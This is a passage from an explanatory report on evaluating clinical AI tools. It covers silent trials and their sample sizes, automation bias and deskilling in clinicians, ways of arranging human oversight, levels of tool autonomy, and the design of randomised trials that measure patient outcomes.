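cases = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

Estimating a sensitivity near 60% to within five percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.0025, or about 369 sepsis cases. If 1.8% of encounters involve sepsis, as at MetroHealth, the trial must include 369 ÷ 0.018, or about 20,500 encounters.

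MetroHealth, with about 270 encounters a day, would collect enough cases in 11 weeks. A hospital with 10,000 encounters a year would need just over two years. If the smaller hospital accepted a margin of ten points, it could collect the 93 cases it needed in about six months, but with a result of 60%, the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

The X-ray tool has to show a sensitivity of at least 95%. If it finds 97% of collapsed lungs, the margin of error can be no more than two percentage points, which requires about 280 cases of collapsed lung. At four cases a day, the silent run would take ten weeks.

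These figures assume that reviewers check every patient, including those the tool didn't flag. They also apply only to overall sensitivity. About 5% of the sepsis cases at Tufts were in patients under 34, so a similar trial with 369 cases would include only about 19 from that age group.

### When a hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger

A silent trial can put researchers in an awkward position. The tool may flag a collapsed lung on an X-ray that is still far down the reading list, when the only person who can see the flag is a researcher who has agreed not to interfere.

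Many teams avoid the problem by not looking at the tool's outputs during the trial. Bramley and colleagues reviewed the outputs only afterwards, and *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that stored its predictions where clinicians could not see them. This is easy to defend when the output is a predicted length of stay, but harder when it could reveal an emergency.

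The outputs are hidden because nobody yet knows whether they are reliable. The Toronto model flagged every kidney, and acting on its flags could have led to needless invasive tests. Patients in a silent trial also get the same care they would have had without the tool. *Ethical considerations of use of hold‑out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses the harder case of a hospital withholding risk scores from some patients so that it can keep a model up to date. Those scores already guide other patients' care, unlike the scores in a first silent trial.

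But this argument applies only to the tool's flag. If a doctor on the research team opens the film and sees a collapsed lung, they have direct evidence of danger, however unreliable the tool may be. *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research* (Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues, 2020) lists monitoring for adverse events and intervening among researchers' duties, and a lesser duty would be hard to justify here.

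A workable rule is that no one acts on a flag alone, but a clinician on the team who finds an untreated danger in the record must phone the treating doctor at once. The protocol should say who looks at the outputs and when, and the team should record every call. A few calls will hardly affect the results, because the team still counts the first flag and the diagnosis. But if a clinician checks every flag as it appears, the tool is effectively in clinical use. The protocol can also set a number of missed emergencies at which the team stops the trial early and considers launching the tool.

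### What the 2026 review found

The main survey of silent trials is a scoping review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, which covers 75 trials from 16 countries. El Arab and colleagues report that performance often declined between the retrospective test and the silent trial, as it did in the examples above. However, "often" is imprecise, and the published trials may not be typical because hospitals may not report on the tools they dropped.

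The trials also differed in name, in length, in whether they adjusted the threshold and in how they verified outcomes. The silent trials in this section lasted from 2 to 13 months. Many trials in the review focused on technical measures and gave less attention to clinical verification or to the people who would use the tool. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

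Some fields have hardly any silent trials. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running them in pathology, found only one trial in the review that tested a model on standard stained tissue slides. The *STEP* team had run that trial.

### Project CANAIRI and the proposal for mandatory silent trials

Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, is preparing the guidance the field lacks. Its leader is Melissa McCradden, an AI ethicist in Adelaide who used to work at the Toronto hospital that ran the kidney trial. In February 2025 its steering group had 30 members, according to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025). The group planned to study current practice through a literature review and interviews, survey experts to produce practical guidance, and write materials for patients, clinicians, developers and decision-makers.

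CANAIRI prefers the term "translational trial" because it wants these trials to cover more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists data security, workflow, local fairness and patient engagement among the things a silent trial can examine. The Toronto team did some of this by timing the software, which took under a minute per prediction, and surveying 44 patients and families, 68% of whom supported the use of AI in their care.

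McCradden wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools. But Kwong and colleagues say that a trial needs enough patients, AI expertise, data storage and a clinical champion who can secure funding, which many small hospitals don't have. Also, if a tool works, patients go without its benefit during the trial, and a two-year trial could outlast the software version it is testing.

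McCradden replies that early testing reduces waste. The University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI* reports that she has called the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard" because it lets hospitals concentrate on the tools that pass. The Toronto case supports her, since the fault would have been far more expensive to discover after launch. But McCradden co-authored both the Toronto paper and the 2026 review, so much of the case for silent trials comes from the people who propose to require them.

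Requiring silent trials makes most sense for tools that could cause serious harm, and only once there is a standard for the trials to meet. Without a standard, a hospital could comply by running a tool for two weeks without checking any patient's diagnosis. But even a short trial would probably have exposed the Toronto fault, because the model flagged every kidney. A small hospital could therefore run a brief trial to check its own data feed, and pool its cases with other hospitals to estimate sensitivity.

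### Clinicians' responses and patients' outcomes

A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to a tool, because they never see its output. The hospital learns how many alerts the tool would produce, but not how many of them staff would ignore or how many wrong ones they would follow. The trial also can't show whether patients benefit. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* argues that once a model's outputs trigger action, the hospital has to evaluate the whole workflow by comparing outcomes with and without it, ideally in a randomised trial.

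Some technical problems also appear only in live use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, an assistant used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. After launch, observers shadowing clinicians found that slow computer systems were delaying the assistant's feedback, a problem that had not shown up in earlier testing.

Penda also kept shadow mode running after the launch for clinicians who did not have the assistant. It could then see which alerts those clinicians would have received and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who saw the alerts.

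## Arranging human oversight that catches errors

After a silent trial, the hospital lets clinicians see the tool's output, and patients then depend on how clinicians use it. The drafting tool example assumed that doctors catch 60% of the serious errors in the notes they sign, but that number was invented. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch errors should find out how many they catch and which arrangements help them catch more.

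### Automation bias and justified trust

Automation bias can make clinicians rely too much on a tool's output or its lack of warnings, which leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong suggestion. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of computer-read heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary heart drugs and blood thinners in 10%. An error of omission is missing something because the tool gave no warning, as can happen when a radiologist relaxes after the software returns "no findings".

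Psychologists often explain both errors by limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that explained over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military this way. People give less attention to work that a machine seems to be doing, so a busy doctor can over-rely on a tool without deciding to trust it.

| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
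|---|---|---|
| The clinician goes along with it | Justified trust | Possible automation bias |
| The clinician goes against it | Rejected good advice | Caught error |

To identify automation bias, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without the tool. Agreement alone is not a sign of bias, because someone who always accepts the output of a tool that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time. Even accepting a wrong answer is weak evidence of bias, since the clinician might have made the same mistake alone.

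Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how 46 doctors in dermatology responded to right and wrong answers from an AI assistant built on Llama-4 Scout. Each doctor answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and cited sources and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors switched to the right answer in 110 (64%) of the 171 cases where they were wrong at first and the assistant was right. They kept their answer in 31 (65%) of the 48 cases where they were right at first and the assistant was wrong.

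The doctors therefore rejected good advice 61 times and gave up a right answer after bad advice 17 times. They lost more right answers by rejecting good advice because the assistant was usually right. Simply telling the doctors to be more sceptical might have lowered accuracy.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment on automation bias in radiology. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

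Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

A smaller study measured errors of omission. Ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to routine screening. Still, the study is some of the best evidence that when a tool fails to mark a cancer, readers can overlook it even if they would have found it on their own.

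This could also happen with the X-ray tool from the earlier sections. A radiologist who reaches a film low on the reading list knows the tool did not flag it, and may look at it less carefully.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial first released in 2025, tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the group with the planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

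Some of the harm from wrong AI advice has little to do with AI itself. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert.

Wrong advice can also change doctors' actions more than their interpretation of a case. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 fictional breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each resident saw sensible estimates for some cases and misleading ones for others.

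| | Sensible estimate | Misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right BI-RADS category, all residents | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| Right management, all residents | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Right management, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Right management, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Management means the choice between a biopsy, more imaging, a follow-up scan and ordinary annual screening. Only the drop in correct management was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for the category). This is a reason to check the action a doctor took as well as the diagnosis they recorded, though it doesn't prove that management is more vulnerable, because the researchers report no test of the difference between the two drops. The early-stage residents did worst on the cancers, where a falsely low risk estimate cut correct management from 92% to 48%.

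The study had only ten residents in each group, and no participant looked at an actual image. It is not enough to conclude that senior doctors are immune, given how the very experienced radiologists performed in 2023.

### How the tool's error rate changes the result

Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the test suggestions wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. To estimate how the same readers would do with a better tool, we can weight their two results by how often the tool is wrong:

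overall accuracy = (1 − error rate) × accuracy with right advice + error rate × accuracy with wrong advice

| Tool's error rate | Inexperienced radiologists | Very experienced radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| 30% (as in the experiment) | 61.7% | 71.3% |

These figures can't tell a hospital whether to use the tool, because the experiment did not measure how well the radiologists did without it. The tool helps on balance only if its error rate is below a break-even point:

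break-even error rate = (accuracy with right advice − unaided accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice)

If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 75% alone, the tool's break-even error rate is 4.7 ÷ 59.9, or about 8%. If they would have scored 65%, it is about 25%. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time would lower their score in the first case and raise it in the second.

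The calculation assumes that readers respond to a wrong suggestion the same way no matter how rare wrong suggestions are, which may be too optimistic. A reader who has seen 300 correct suggestions in a row may be less alert to the next wrong one than a reader who has just seen several mistakes, so an experiment with many errors could understate the bias while overstating the total damage. Real tools also tend to fail on difficult films, which readers might have misread anyway.

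The breast-imaging study had no unaided comparison either. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) shows a simple way to get one. Each physician decided how to treat four to six complex cases and saw AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. Physicians made nearly eight different treatment choices per case on average, which shows how hard it can be to say which advice is wrong. A hospital could copy this design with its own staff and old records before launching an AI tool.

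Asking staff whether they trust the tool is a poor substitute for such a test. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. The same paper describes a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice of any kind, so results from one profession may not apply to another.

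### What the reviews found

Evidence on what makes AI advice work is limited, despite the number of papers. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

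Researchers studied expertise more than any other factor. AI advice helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six and helped experts more in two. In two other comparisons, experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. A hospital can therefore expect junior staff to gain at least as much from a tool as senior staff in most cases, but also to need more protection from its mistakes.

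Explanations, such as a coloured patch over the suspicious part of a scan, had no consistent effect on clinicians' performance. Of 13 studies that measured it, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations were especially harmful when the AI was wrong, because they made its answer more convincing. Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers should stop trying to raise trust in general and aim for "appropriate trust", which means accepting advice only when it deserves it.

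In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly and found 140 studies, 86% of which reported a positive result. However, they also counted faster work and user acceptance as positive results, and only four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions measured what happened to patients.

The main synthesis on language models is a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (not the team that reviewed AI safety challenges in 2024), summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026). Clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varied with the model, the type of case and the study design. The risk of bias was substantial, as was the risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. The average benefit can't show whether a particular tool will help a particular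 group of doctors, and it doesn't separate out the cases in which the model was wrong, which matter most for oversight.

### Loss of unaided skill

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use. A doctor who can no longer do a task can't check whether the tool has done it properly, or take over when the network fails.

The main evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. The centres introduced software that marks suspected growths during colonoscopies, but doctors still did some examinations without it. In unaided examinations, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

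A fall of six percentage points is large for experienced doctors, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not assign patients at random, and the patients still examined without the software may have been less likely to have adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling and treats the result as an early signal, which seems reasonable.

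Users might also learn bad habits from a tool. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) describe their earlier experiment, in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. They also cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' own decisions changed after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions, apparently because they had picked up the model's criteria.

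Hospitals could have doctors do some of their work without the tool and track how they perform, though nobody seems to have tested whether this preserves skill. Tracking is also difficult, because a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one. A group of hospitals could collect that many, but an individual doctor does too few to be checked this way.

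### Judging first and seeing the advice later

A hospital can require clinicians to record their own judgement before the tool shows its advice. They then have to look at the whole film or think through the whole case, so they are less likely to miss something because the tool didn't flag it. The hospital can also compare this unaided judgement with the final decision to see, for every case, whether the advice corrected a mistake, caused one or made no difference.

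In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors recorded their own answers before seeing the assistant's. They then corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They still abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the assistant was wrong. There is little evidence on whether the order matters. Only one of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed compared giving advice before and after the clinician's own decision. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

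This arrangement takes time, so it suits tools that a hospital buys to improve accuracy but defeats the purpose of tools bought to save time. It is also a poor fit for drafting tools, because a doctor who had already written a discharge note would have no use for the AI's draft.

When the AI acts as a second reader, the clinician finishes the work first and the software then checks it. This adds much less work if the software flags only the cases where it disagrees. Strong and colleagues mention a study of bleeding in the brain in which AI support worked best in this role. However, clinicians who know a second check is coming may read less carefully, which would bring back the errors of omission that the arrangement is meant to prevent. A hospital can test for this by comparing clinicians' first readings with readings from before it introduced the tool.

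### Confidence signals, sources and warnings

Displaying an AI tool's confidence in its output could help clinicians decide when to check it. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, displaying the AI's confidence improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the displayed confidence was high. Confidence ratings are useful only to the extent that they match how often the tool is right, and a mistake displayed with high confidence may be worse than one displayed with no rating.

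The best recent evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

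The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models of different families, not ChatGPT's own confidence, so the physicians who saw it effectively had three extra opinions. Those opinions are useful to a doctor, and a hospital could buy or build a system that provides them, but the trial doesn't show that a single model can warn people about its own mistakes. It also can't show how much the accuracy figure contributed, because the same physicians saw both the figure and the traffic light.

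Citations are a riskier signal. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether each cited source supported the assistant's answer. When the assistant was wrong, doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer. This may overstate the effect of the citations, since a doctor already persuaded by an answer might also have judged its sources more favorably. Still, tying answers to vetted sources, which reduces hallucinations, could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

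The form of a model's explanation also affects how well doctors use its advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning from the language model improved their accuracy most. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because a list contains no reasoning to check.

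Warnings about AI errors are easy to give and help a little. Vicente and Matute asked 175 students to imagine they were clinicians and diagnose an invented disease from the colours of cells in a picture, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Students who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors also helped.

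In a third experiment, however, people who had the warning and the AI made more errors than people with no AI. This result is less damning than it looks, because almost anyone can see which colour is more common, so the AI could introduce errors but do little to prevent them. A hospital should use the "wrong 20% of the time" wording anyway, since it costs nothing.

### Training staff with planted errors

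Hospitals try training first, but there is little evidence that it works. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training and were still misled, though the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, knowing more about AI either made no difference to performance or lowered it. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, cites recent work in which language models seemed to help more when doctors had training.

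General lessons about AI may be the wrong kind of training. A doctor who signs AI-drafted discharge notes needs to know that the tool tends to leave out pending test results, and needs practice finding what is missing.

The hospital can also measure how many errors doctors catch during that practice. Suppose 20 doctors each review a set of drafts based on old records, and the team has planted ten serious errors in each set. If the doctors catch 120 of the 200 errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. The true interval is somewhat wider because errors reviewed by the same doctor are not independent. The team can then check which kinds of error the doctors missed and change the screen, the time allowed or the training. Doctors who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they do in routine work, so the hospital should treat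 the result as a best case.

### Referring only the doubtful cases

Since nobody can check every case carefully, a hospital might let the tool handle the cases it rates as clear and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Whether this is safer depends on how reliably the tool flags the cases it would get wrong.

With the drafting tool, eight of the 20 serious errors a day get through when doctors review all 1,000 notes. Now suppose the tool marks 200 notes as doubtful, and doctors review only those but have time to catch 80% of the errors in them. If the doubtful notes contain *d* of the 20 errors, the number that get through is

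errors that get through = (20 − *d*) + 0.2 × *d* = 20 − 0.8 × *d*

If 15 of the errors are among the doubtful notes, eight still get through and the hospital has only saved time. If 18 are, between five and six get through, and if ten are, 12 get through. In the earlier test of rule-based checks, five of the 30 outputs that passed were potentially harmful, so a hospital should not assume that the unmarked notes are free of errors.

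The best evidence for using software to decide how much human review each case gets comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast screening program. Software scored each mammogram, and the score helped decide whether one radiologist or two would read it. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 with the usual two readers, while the reading workload fell by 44%. The trial supports giving doubtful cases more attention, but because a radiologist still read every mammogram, it does not support leaving the others unread.

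### The case against relying on a human in the loop

Critics of human oversight argue that having a person approve each output often makes a system look safe without making it much safer. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, says this approval is not enough if clinicians can't reliably detect the errors, have no time to look for them or have too many outputs to review. The hospital bought the drafting tool to save time, but if a proper check against the record takes five minutes, checking 1,000 notes a day would take 83 hours of doctors' time.

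Sánchez adds that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A colonoscopist can see in a second whether a marked spot is a growth, but a physician can't check a fluent argument for a rare disease that quickly. Even careful clinicians can't detect some failures while treating individual patients. Doctors who saw the first Epic sepsis model's alerts one patient at a time could not tell that it was missing two-thirds of cases.

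Defenders of human oversight can reply that even a weak check catches some errors. In Kenya, clinicians appeared to ignore 48 of the 115 potentially harmful responses from GPT-4o, and the doctors in the dermatology study kept to their own judgment in most cases where the assistant was wrong. The experiments also use invented cases, and people may be more careful when a real patient could die.

Both sides are partly right, and they disagree less once they specify which errors the human is supposed to catch. A clinician who knows the patient can notice that a draft describes the wrong leg, but not that sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 85%, so someone else has to check for that in the data. A hazard analysis should therefore not list "a doctor reviews the output" as if review removed the risk. It should give the measured rate at which reviewers catch errors, or at least an honest guess.

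### The case for letting some tools act alone

Perhaps people should step aside if they add little to a good tool. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. The median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved when working with a newer system, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

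In the dermatology study, the AI assistant's own answers were right about 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who used it, based on the figures in Chanda et al. In an analysis of 52 clinical studies (cited in Strong et al.), it was uncommon for a clinician-AI team to outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The leading models of mid-2026 also scored higher alone on the NOHARM cases than generalist physicians with AI help.

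Some tools already work without a doctor. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software examined photographs of the eye for diabetic damage and decided on its own who needed a specialist. It found 87.2% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It missed about one case in eight. That would be troubling if the patient could see a specialist instead, but it may be a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise have no eye examination.

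The main objection to letting a tool act alone is that whoever prepared a written test case has already done much of the doctor's work. Someone had to ask the patient the right questions, notice a faint rash and decide which facts belonged in the summary. Most randomised studies of language models have used such cases rather than live consultations, according to the 2026 simulation study. A high score on them is good evidence that a model reasons well from a complete account, but not that it would be safe without someone to provide one. A tool acting alone could also repeat the same mistake on hundreds of patients before anyone checked, with nobody to stop it or take the blame.

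Eye screening avoids most of these difficulties because the question is narrow, the input is a photograph, and a positive result leads only to a specialist's examination. Where a task has those features and a trial in real patients supports the tool, requiring a person to approve each result may add delay and little safety. For open-ended diagnosis and treatment, the evidence does not yet justify removing the doctor, but it gives reason to doubt that a doctor's approval protects patients from a wrong answer.

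A hospital doesn't have to choose between full control and none. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy, here with examples for a tool that arranges follow-up care:

| Level | What the tool may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Give information | Summarise the hospital stay |
| A1 | Give advice | Suggest a follow-up clinic |
| A2 | Prepare an action that a person must approve each time | Fill in a referral for the doctor to send |
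| A3 | Act within fixed limits without approval each time | Send routine referrals itself |
| A4 | Manage care over time and adapt | Change the follow-up plan as results arrive |

Each action has its own level, so one tool can be at A0 for summaries and A2 for referrals. Liu and Liu place the two important boundaries before A2, where the tool first prepares an action that a person can start with one click, and before A3, where the tool acts without that click. The X-ray tool seems to be at A3 already, because it moves films up the list without anyone approving each move, even though a radiologist makes every diagnosis. Liu and Liu also want hospitals to decide in advance what conditions should move a tool to a lower level. The X-ray tool has one such rule, which returns its list to order of arrival when the network fails.

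Liu and Liu say that nobody has yet tested whether different people would assign the same levels under the proposed scheme, or whether using it improves care. They also stress that a tool doesn't have to be given more autonomy and can stay at A1 or A2 permanently.

### Oversight after the launch

Whichever oversight arrangement a hospital chooses, someone has to maintain it after deployment. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reported that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none with a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing.

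This finding is weaker than the headline suggests. Yesil's article is a short news item that does not name the review, so it is hard to check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal. The studies reported no such mechanism, but some may have had one. Even if none of the 12 had any oversight and they were a random sample of deployments, the true share with oversight could be as high as about a quarter.

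Other figures are less bleak but still poor. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 systematic review, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after launch in 2024. Both results can be true, because a hospital's data team may check a tool's accuracy every month without hearing from any clinician that nurses have stopped reading the alerts.

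*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 consensus statement, describes the clinicians' role as helping to choose outcomes that matter to patients and reporting how the tool is changing decisions and teamwork, including signs of alert fatigue. For the drafting tool, the hospital could give two doctors the authority to have it switched off and paid time each month to compare a random sample of signed notes with the records.

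## Testing in live care: trials that measure patient outcomes

A tool may not help patients even if it passes its silent trial and clinicians check its output carefully. Finding out whether it helps requires a trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without it.

### Why an accurate tool may not help patients

Suppose a sepsis tool correctly flags 100 patients in a year. Doctors are already treating 50 of them. For another 20, the alert comes too late to change anything, and staff ignore it for 10 of the remaining 30. That leaves 20 patients who get treatment earlier because of the tool. If earlier treatment makes no difference to 18 of them, the 100 correct alerts save two lives.

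The numbers above are invented, but real trials have run into the same problems. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) includes a trial with 5,071 surgical patients. Clinicians predicted deaths within 30 days about equally well with a model's help (AUROC 0.793) and without it (0.780), so the model apparently added little to what they already knew. In a Danish trial, software that analysed emergency calls detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but the dispatchers often ignored its alerts. They recognised 93.7% of arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

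Comparing outcomes before and after a launch is cheaper than a trial but can mislead. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* describes four English hospital groups that introduced digital sepsis alerts. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four. After the researchers adjusted for patient mix, admission patterns and existing trends, only one group had a statistically significant fall linked to the alert. The other three could have credited their alerts with improvements that might have happened anyway.

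### Starting with a small supervised study

The first live study should be small. A hospital might turn on its sepsis tool in two wards for six weeks, with a doctor from the project team on call. The team would record every alert, how staff responded and any near misses, and could immediately change the tool's display or stop the study. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for this stage, lists what researchers should report about how people used the tool, what errors occurred and what the team changed during the study.

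Such a study can expose a confusing screen or a dangerous habit, but it can't establish that the tool is safe or beneficial. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm from the tool, the true rate could still be about 3%. This is the time to fix the tool's faults, because the team shouldn't alter it during the trial that follows.

### Choosing what to randomise

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool by chance, so any other differences between the groups should also be due to chance. They can randomise patients, clinicians or whole sites. In a stepped-wedge trial, they randomise the order in which sites start using the tool.

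| What chance decides | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients | Needs the fewest patients | A clinician may apply what the tool taught them to patients in the other group |
| Which clinicians | Each clinician always works the same way | Colleagues share patients and talk to each other |
| Which wards or hospitals | Suits a tool that changes how a whole team works | Needs many patients, and a few sites can differ a lot by chance |
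| When each site starts | Every site gets the tool in the end | Other changes over time can look like effects of the tool |

Contamination occurs when the tool affects patients in the comparison group. In a trial of a GPT-4o assistant in Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients, because clinicians could not be expected to forget the assistant's advice between patients. Even so, 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups, and a faulty setting briefly gave some comparison clinicians access to the assistant. Contamination makes the groups more alike, which can hide a harm as well as a benefit.

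Randomising individual patients can exaggerate a tool's benefit. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to flag chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, and flagged films move up the reading list in only one group of patients. Because both groups share the list, each film that moves up pushes others down, including those of comparison patients with collapsed lungs. These patients wait longer than they would without the tool, which makes the tool look better than it is. Switching the tool on and off on randomly chosen days would avoid most of this problem. The hospital would also have to measure waiting times, because injuries from delay are too rare to compare at a single hospital.

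### How many patients a cluster trial needs

A trial that randomises clinicians or sites is called a cluster trial. It needs more patients because those of one clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity, and 0 means that two patients of the same clinician are no more alike than any other two. The number of patients must rise by the design effect:

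design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation

If each clinician has 100 patients and the correlation between outcomes of the same clinician's patients is 0.02, randomising clinicians instead of patients multiplies the required sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98. A trial that would need 2,000 individually randomised patients therefore needs 5,960, or about 60 clinicians.

Recruiting more clinicians helps much more than recruiting more patients per clinician. At this correlation, 100 patients of one clinician provide as much information as about 34 patients who each see a different clinician, and 1,000 provide only as much as about 48.

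The correlation is hard to know in advance. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. If they had assumed 0.02, they would have needed nearly twice as many patients. The analysis also has to allow for clustering, or the confidence interval will be too narrow and a chance difference may look like a real one.

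### What reviews of randomised trials found

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024), the standard early survey, covers 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. Of these, 70 (81%) had a favourable main result. But 54 (63%) took place at a single centre, and the main outcome in 46 (54%) was diagnostic, such as how many growths a doctor found. The median trial had 359 patients. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 of the trials, and four groups had run 24 of those. Han and colleagues warned that researchers had probably left some disappointing results unpublished.

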